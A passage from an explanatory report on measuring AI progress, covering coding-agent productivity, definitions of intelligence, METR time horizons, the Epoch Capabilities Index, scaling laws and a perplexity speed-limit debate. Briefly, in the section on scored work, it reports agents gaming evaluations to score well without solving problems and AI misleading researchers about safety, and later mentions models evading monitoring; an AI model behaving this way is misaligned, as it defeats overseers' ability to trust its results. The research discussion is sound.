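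METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of coding work by seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times across the seven people. METR treats these as rough upper limits, since people may give AI tasks that they would never have done themselves. For example, at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't put Anthropic four years ahead, because no one was going to spend four years on them.

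Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the figure is still informative. METR reports that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. In the simplest such model, research output rises as a power of the amount of code. If that power is one-third, 8 times as much code gives twice the output. But if the extra code is mostly tests and cleanup, the power could be much lower.

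Even a correct figure for individual productivity wouldn't measure the effect on AI progress. The previous section gave two estimates of how much staff speed matters. If staff became four times as productive, progress would speed up by about 30% under one estimate and about 80% under the other.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly its staff have adopted agents. Until June 2026, agents spent less total time working for the research organization than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

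These figures measure the inputs to research rather than its results. An agent that works for eight hours without making progress counts as much as one that finds a better training method. The growing share of computing power that companies use to run agents has the same problem. In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most cases, partly because the agents used their GPUs inefficiently, so a better agent might have used less compute and found more.

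Measures of AI use can also miss important contributions. High-level planning makes up only a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but planning doesn't take much text. For example, a one-sentence recommendation to drop a project could save more work than thousands of lines of code.

The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025. Less formal evidence comes from several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

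The figures on human help are more useful for judging autonomy. When the agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. The companies define their tasks differently, so these figures don't show that Claude is more independent than the other company's agents. Both companies used AI to judge success, and staff may avoid giving an agent work they expect it to fail at.

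A more direct measure would be how many of the improvements in a new model came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish such figures. Even then, someone would have to decide who deserves credit when a person suggests an idea and an agent makes it work.

### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen of the researchers described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up people's work, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and eventually carry out complete research cycles. Four suggested tracking this progress by the length of task an AI could handle, from one or two hours at the time to projects of 40 hours or more.

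Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the middle of that path. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, but OpenAI's researchers still have to step in on much shorter ones. Both can be true because METR's measure uses tasks with clear goals and requires a model to succeed only half the time.

The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. That could be because company researchers had seen more capable systems, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work at those companies. The sample can't distinguish between these explanations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

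Many of them also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, because compute is scarce and they want to stay ahead of competitors. If companies do this, outside tests like METR's will increasingly measure models weaker than the ones doing the research.

### Why a score makes such a difference

When results can be scored, an agent can replace judgment with many attempts. Chen and colleagues' agents could try all 150 methods, so they didn't need to know in advance which would work. Each attempt took half an hour on one GPU, or about 75 GPU-hours in total. Pretraining a model like the larger Olmo 3 once for each of 150 methods would take more than 150 million GPU-hours, so researchers have to judge from small experiments which ideas will still work on a large model.

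One reply is that AI research may not need much judgment because, as Clark argues, most progress is incremental. The NanoGPT contest is a good test of this argument. People have cut the training time by 57% since January 2025 through small improvements, none of which reduced it by more than 8%. Although the contest had a clear score and cheap experiments, the best agent in July could reduce the time by only about another 1.5%. Incremental work can evidently require ideas that agents don't easily find. Stronger models might find them, and people working with agents might find them sooner.

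AI could also learn to write its own tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. That would turn more of the work into the kind that agents already do well. But their agents kept finding ways to score well without solving the problem, and people had to notice this and change the test. An AI that designed both the method and the test might miss the same flaw in both.

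This is especially worrying for work that people can't easily check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them, just by making mistakes that the researchers fail to catch.

Full autonomy would require AI to do this unscored work as well. In the sample test described earlier, a company's AI would get one page of goals and a year to decide for itself what to measure, which results to trust and which ideas to try in a full-scale training run. None of these experiments gave AI that much responsibility. Even when Claude Sonnet 5 helped train a more capable model, people had already chosen the ten problems and the test for whether they were fixed.

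## Can intelligence be measured on a scale that supports growth claims?

If AI's intelligence grows exponentially, some number that measures it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. Chalmers's example, in which each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, also requires such a number. The main candidates are two mathematical definitions of intelligence and two scores based on tests.

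### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they imagine putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate. In each one, the agent receives observations and rewards, chooses actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible. No environment gives more than 1 unit of reward in total. The agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards, with simpler environments counting for more:

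$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A simple program that kept a table of which actions had earned rewards would score higher.

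Nobody can calculate this score. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program outputs, but some of those never stop running, and no general method can tell which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test by approximating the score.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for most uses of $K$. In this formula, however, a difference of 30 bits changes an environment's weight about a billionfold. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, with a suitably chosen language, any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The language gives a very short description to a world that gives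 zero reward forever after any deviation from that behavior. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Such languages are contrived, but Leike and Hutter saw no agreed way to pick out a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, which is the reason for favoring simple environments at all.

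Even an exact score couldn't grow exponentially for long, because the scale has a maximum. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, reaches that maximum. An agent with half of AIXI's score could double its score only once.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge of a game, and one plays it well after 10 rounds while the other needs 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up equally good.

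Chollet's formal definition accounts for what the system already knew about a task, how much relevant new information it received during practice, and how far the final test differs from the practice. These quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. The definition also weights each task by how much people value skill at it. Chollet considers those weights subjective and rejects one absolute scale for all possible minds.

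In practice, researchers use Chollet's ARC puzzles, which are easy for people but hard to solve by memorization. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, notes that these tests don't use the formal definition. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by how well other people did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the puzzles might measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle and little else. A rising ARC score may well be evidence of progress, but it isn't the quantity Chollet defined.

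### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has a familiar unit, which is probably one reason it became so popular. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a later analysis of its data describe how METR arrives at it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean). For 29% of tasks it relies on an expert's figure instead.
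3. An AI agent attempts each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability of success $p$ falls as the human time $t$ rises:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one-half, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

If $t$ is in minutes, $\alpha$ describes how well the AI does on one-minute tasks, and $\beta$ describes how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks.

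### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's documentation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they tried on 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

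$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are, so a weak model tested only on the first can share a scale with a strong model tested only on the second.

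The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change its predictions. Epoch AI therefore chose the numbers for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher on this scale, but it would be 67% higher if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, so the percentage doesn't show how much more capable GPT-5 is. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scores of this type as an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios aren't.

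### Which abilities should count?

AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, so any single score for capability depends on the mix of tasks. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A different mix of tasks could therefore change which company is ahead and by how much.

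Statistical methods don't remove the choice. *Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability scores if they fail on different questions. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the data, but people still choose which benchmarks to include, and a very specialized model may get a low ECI. This matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI that was brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else could change the world without an impressive score.

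### Why an ordering does not fix the distances

Even if everybody agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart to put them. Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed this problem, and illustrates it with chess.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against one another. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (ignoring draws), and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by 10 again. Here is a program that gains 100 points a year, playing an opponent that stays at 2,000:

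| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its chance of winning has almost stopped rising.

The time horizon grows roughly exponentially with the ECI, much as the odds of winning do with the difference in Elo ratings. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, where $C_m$ is the model's capability score. This formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year, which means their time horizon grew 7.6-fold a year, or doubled about every four months. The same progress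 can therefore be accurately described as steady or explosive, depending on which measure is used.

Data can go some way towards showing which scale is right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Without this assumption, they found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

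That is an improvement, and their model also predicts success better than METR's. But their difficulty scale depends on an assumption about how ability and difficulty combine to produce success, and its units are arbitrary. They also plotted each AI's underlying ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis. So the same data show exponential growth in the time horizon but roughly linear growth in ability.

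Hernández-Orallo wants a scale with a true zero. His test asks AI models to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. He measures the difficulty of each sequence in bits, based on how improbable the simplest statement of the rule is under a small reference model and how long that model takes to apply it. The 12 models he tested tended to do worse on sequences that were harder by this measure (a rank correlation of −0.79), and their abilities agreed fairly well with the ECI (+0.76).

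On this scale, it makes sense to say that one AI is twice as able as another. But each additional bit doubles the work a general trial-and-error search would need. An AI that gained 10 bits a year would improve linearly in bits, while the amount of search it could replace would grow 1,024-fold each year. The scale's true zero doesn't settle whether to call the number of bits or the amount of search the AI's intelligence.

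### What stays the same when the scale changes

Ord shows that at least one feature of growth survives many changes of scale. Exponential growth doesn't always survive them. If a measure $A$ doubles every year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount each year, which is linear growth. Growth faster than any exponential doesn't always survive either. If $A = e^{e^t}$, its natural logarithm is $e^t$, an ordinary exponential.

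A finite-time singularity remains after taking the logarithm. For example, if $A = 10/(10-t)$, with $t$ in years, $A$ starts at 1 and reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, 100 after 9.9 and 1,000 after 9.99. Its base-10 logarithm rises only from 0 to 3 in that time, but it also passes every finite number before year 10.

In general, if $A$ grows at a rate $f(A)$, the time it takes to rise from $A_0$ to infinity is

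$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

Renaming the levels doesn't change how long it takes to get through them. In the example, $f(A) = A^2/10$. If $B$ is the natural logarithm of $A$, then $dB/dt = e^B/10$, and $B$ reaches infinity on the same day as $A$. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one measure has a singularity, any similar measure has one too.

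This result offers little help to anyone watching real AI systems. No finite set of measurements includes infinity, and a suitable choice of scale can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line over the period observed. Ord accepts that such measurements can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the growth. The result also doesn't cover scales with a ceiling, such as universal intelligence, which can't reach infinity even if other measures do.

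Measures can fail to be similar because one is broader than another. Ord gives the example of effective compute. Even with unlimited effective compute, current methods might not produce an AI that is good at work whose quality no program can check. Effective compute could then have a singularity while a broader measure of ability leveled off.

### When infinity means very little

Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 hours and its developers remove one of them each month. The mean time between failures starts at 100 hours and reaches 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, because no mistakes are left. Over the same ten months, the share of hours without a mistake rises only from 99% to 100%.

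Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole included a quantity that became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there.

A time horizon could become infinite in a similar way. Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in METR's set, for tasks of any length. With METR's 50% threshold, it could mean even less than that. The table uses METR's formula for an AI that always succeeds at 90% of one-minute tasks but gets better at keeping up this performance as tasks get longer, so that $\beta$ falls:

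| $\beta$ | Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49% | 7 hours |
| 0.125 | 75% | 3,300 hours |
| 0.0625 | 84% | 640 million hours |
| 0 | 90% | Infinite |

The AI in the last row still fails one task in ten. It is a far better worker than the AI in the first row, but not infinitely better. METR's tasks also don't test whether it can learn on the job or have original ideas, so it might be unable to do either.

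This affects forecasts. In its note, METR says there is a good argument that an AI with full human generality would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project builds such growth into its model. According to METR, changing only the parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on that parameter. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, partly because an AI that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways.

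### Claims that need no scale of intelligence

Some claims about rapid progress don't need a number for intelligence, because compute, money and time have units of their own. One measure of algorithmic efficiency is the compute needed to match GPT-2, which has fallen 700-fold. That figure is the same whether GPT-2's level is called 5 or 5,000, though it does depend on which test defines the level. Similarly, METR used money as the unit when it estimated what people would charge for the same speedup in the NanoGPT contest.

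Claims about calendar time depend less on the choice of scale. Suppose $A(t)$ is the progress that human researchers alone would have made by time $t$. AI that made research ten times as fast would produce $A(10t)$. Ord describes this as a decade of human-only progress every year, and thinks it would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if the curve kept its shape. The claim of a tenfold speedup stays the same if $A$ is replaced with its logarithm.

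Each restatement leaves something out. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would let a company run a thousand times as many copies of today's best model on the same chips. It might also let the company train a better model, but we can't tell from the efficiency gain what that model could do. Ord therefore calls this rapid growth an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", and notes that an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled separately. Measures based on human prices or working times also can't cover tasks that no human can do.

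Measuring progress in calendar time requires knowing how fast people would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Old records help for levels already reached. Beyond those, someone has to extend the human-only trend, and the result depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the ECI rose from 150 to 165 last year, while the best time horizon rose from 2 hours to 16. (When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.) This year the ECI reaches 180 and the horizon reaches 128 hours. If the human-only trend is a straight line on the ECI, this year's gain equals one year of human-only progress. If the trend is a straight line in hours, rising by 14 a year, the gain equals eight years. A longer record would show which line had fitted better so far, but that line might not keep fitting.

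METR's finding that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 has a milder version of this problem. Research may have sped up, or points may have become easier to gain above the level that models had reached by then, just as minutes of time horizon were evidently easier to gain between 2 and 30. One way to check would be to see whether slower companies also speed up when they pass the same levels. If they do, without having automated much of their research, the scale is probably responsible. The check isn't perfect, because slower companies can copy the leaders' methods.

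## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

A measure of AI ability would support much stronger claims about growth if it came with a rule for how scores rise as developers add resources. Scaling laws are the closest thing AI research has to such a rule. They are formulas, fitted to experiments, that use a language model's size and the amount of text it learns from to estimate how well it will predict text. Developers use them to plan training runs in which mistakes would be expensive.

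### Prediction error, parameters and data

A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30.

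Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law with compute. Each time compute grows by a given factor, loss shrinks by the same percentage. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should mainly build a bigger model, with about 5.5 times the parameters, and train it on only 1.8 times the data.

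That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and data should grow together. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to the fact that the 2020 team had left some parameters out of its count, which matters a lot in small models.

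Hoffmann and colleagues also published a formula for the loss, but with constants that didn't fit their own data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a chart for *Chinchilla Scaling* and fitted the formula again:

$$L(N,D) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because part of the text is unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

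DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. Training compute is roughly $6ND$ operations, so ten times as many parameters and tokens would take a hundred times the compute, and the predicted loss would fall to 1.886.

Using a hundred times the compute lowers the total loss by only 4%, but it reduces the part above the floor, which is the only part that can fall, from 0.157 to 0.069. With the best balance of parameters and data, that part is proportional to compute raised to the power $-0.178$, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

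The formula also shows how much compute a better balance between model size and training data can save. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.000. A model with Chinchilla's balance could have reached that loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

### Why would the curves be power laws?

Networks follow a power law without having been designed to, and there are two main theories of why. One concerns the geometry of the data. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that a network divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and makes a simple approximation in each. If the data vary in $d$ independent ways, halving the width of the cells requires $2^d$ times as many cells. On their assumptions, the error is proportional to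 the fourth power of the cell width, so a model with $N$ parameters has an error proportional to $N^{-4/d}$.

This worked in small experiments where they could set the dimension themselves. For real text it is hard to pin down. The exponent of 0.348 in the corrected formula implies about 11 or 12 dimensions, while the 2020 law's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53. (The 2020 law had no floor, which makes its exponent smaller.)

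The other theory, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If the $k$th skill is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills has a remaining error proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but its average error falls smoothly as it learns thousands of them.

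The skills theory predicts how the formula's two exponents are related. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, and the model needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, then an exponent of $\alpha$ for parameters implies an exponent of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for data. With the original parameter exponent of 0.34, the theory gives 0.25 for data, fairly close to the measured 0.28. With the corrected constants, it gives 0.26, but the measured value is 0.37. This counts against this simple version of the theory but doesn't refute the idea of separate skills.

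The theories disagree about what research could change. If the exponent comes from the dimension of the data, a better network design should lower the loss curve without making it steeper. If the skills theory is right, developers could make the curve steeper by choosing data that contain more of the rare skills. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* that, in theory, a good enough method of discarding uninformative examples could make error fall faster than a power law. Neither theory predicts how quickly anyone will find such a method.

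### Reinforcement learning

Much less is public about how reinforcement learning scales. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, but it did not publish the compute figures.

The most thorough public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its curves are S-shaped. The pass rate $R$ on held-back problems rises with compute $C$ from a starting value $R_0$ towards a ceiling $A$:

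$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and $B$ is 1. The model reaches 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 56% at nine times that compute, and it can't pass 60% however much compute it gets. Khatri and colleagues found that many details of a recipe affect only how fast the model approaches the ceiling, but that some recipes have higher ceilings. They also predicted the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages.

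So reinforcement learning can also be predictable, for one recipe and one kind of problem. But no published formula predicts how a model's general ability changes when a company trains it on thousands of kinds of tasks.

### From prediction error to ability

Loss is useful to developers because it changes smoothly, but people care about what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once they reached a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.76. GPT-4 was at about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted a burst of new mathematics from those two numbers. In OpenAI's post, Pachocki accepts that it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level.

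The same loss can also go with very different abilities. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in December with figures for OpenAI's models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
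| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but their ability scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but ranks third in ability. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

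Ability can also be compared with compute directly, without using the loss. The ECI rises by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI uses this trend to work out how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better software. But the trend is fitted to data. Nobody has derived it, and neither the loss formula nor either theory of power laws implies it.

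The trend over time has already changed once. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A forecast made in the summer of 2024 by extending the older trend would have missed more than half of the progress that followed.

### Should perplexity set a speed limit?

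These gaps became a policy question in November 2026 because the shared safety standards Pachocki proposed include limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

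Pachocki argues that pretraining creates the intelligence and later training draws it out. He expects more transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity.

Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the capability gained through reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was more capable.

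凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the other two. Developers could easily stay under the limit by making the number look worse without weakening the model. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

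Kaplan would track loss together with ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Pachocki is still right that a very low loss is a warning sign whatever happens later in training, and Kaplan agrees that loss tends to put a lower bound on ability, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. But loss doesn't put an upper bound on ability.

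OpenAI's figures also seem to show pretraining speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Measured ability did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Pachocki attributes the change in pretraining mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

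Part of it could be an artifact. Toby Ord suspects so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes their losses per token hard to compare. If a passage has 250 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, the total loss is 225. If the same passage is split into 200 larger tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.125, although the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before.

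The unknown floor is a bigger problem when converting loss into a rate of progress. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and nobody knows how much of that code is unpredictable. With the exponent of 0.178 from the corrected formula, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 5 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 40 times if it is 0.6.

### When the recipe changes

A scaling law describes how one training recipe performs as it is scaled up. Automated researchers would mostly change the recipe, so their effect would be algorithmic progress. Estimates of its rate so far vary widely.

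*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The later paper on the ECI by Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and found a gain of about sixfold a year. There are also rumors of tenfold gains inside companies. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies get such figures by asking how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model.

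These numbers measure different things. Benchmarks include the gains from reinforcement learning, most of which don't show up in loss. The choice of starting model also matters. If one company first reaches some level of performance by using a lot of compute with a poor training method, whoever reaches it next will appear to have made a huge advance.

Outsiders also have to guess how much compute the companies used. Suppose a year's progress was equivalent to a 20-fold increase in effective compute. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithms account for a factor of 5, but if it only doubled, they account for a factor of 10. Anthropic now says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, well below what outsiders had assumed.

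### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the progress came from by removing known improvements from small models one at a time. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but these experiments, together with results from other papers, explained less than a 100-fold gain.

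Most of the rest came from switching from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Including this switch, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain at large scale, while small models had improved far less.

A small difference in steepness can produce an efficiency gain that grows with scale. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power $-0.15$ under an old recipe and $-0.18$ under a new one, and the two losses are equal at some small scale. The new recipe is then 4 times as efficient in a run 1,000 times larger, and 16 times as efficient in a run a million times larger. The difference in steepness also counts against the simplest reading of the geometric theory, since the data were the same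 and only the network changed.

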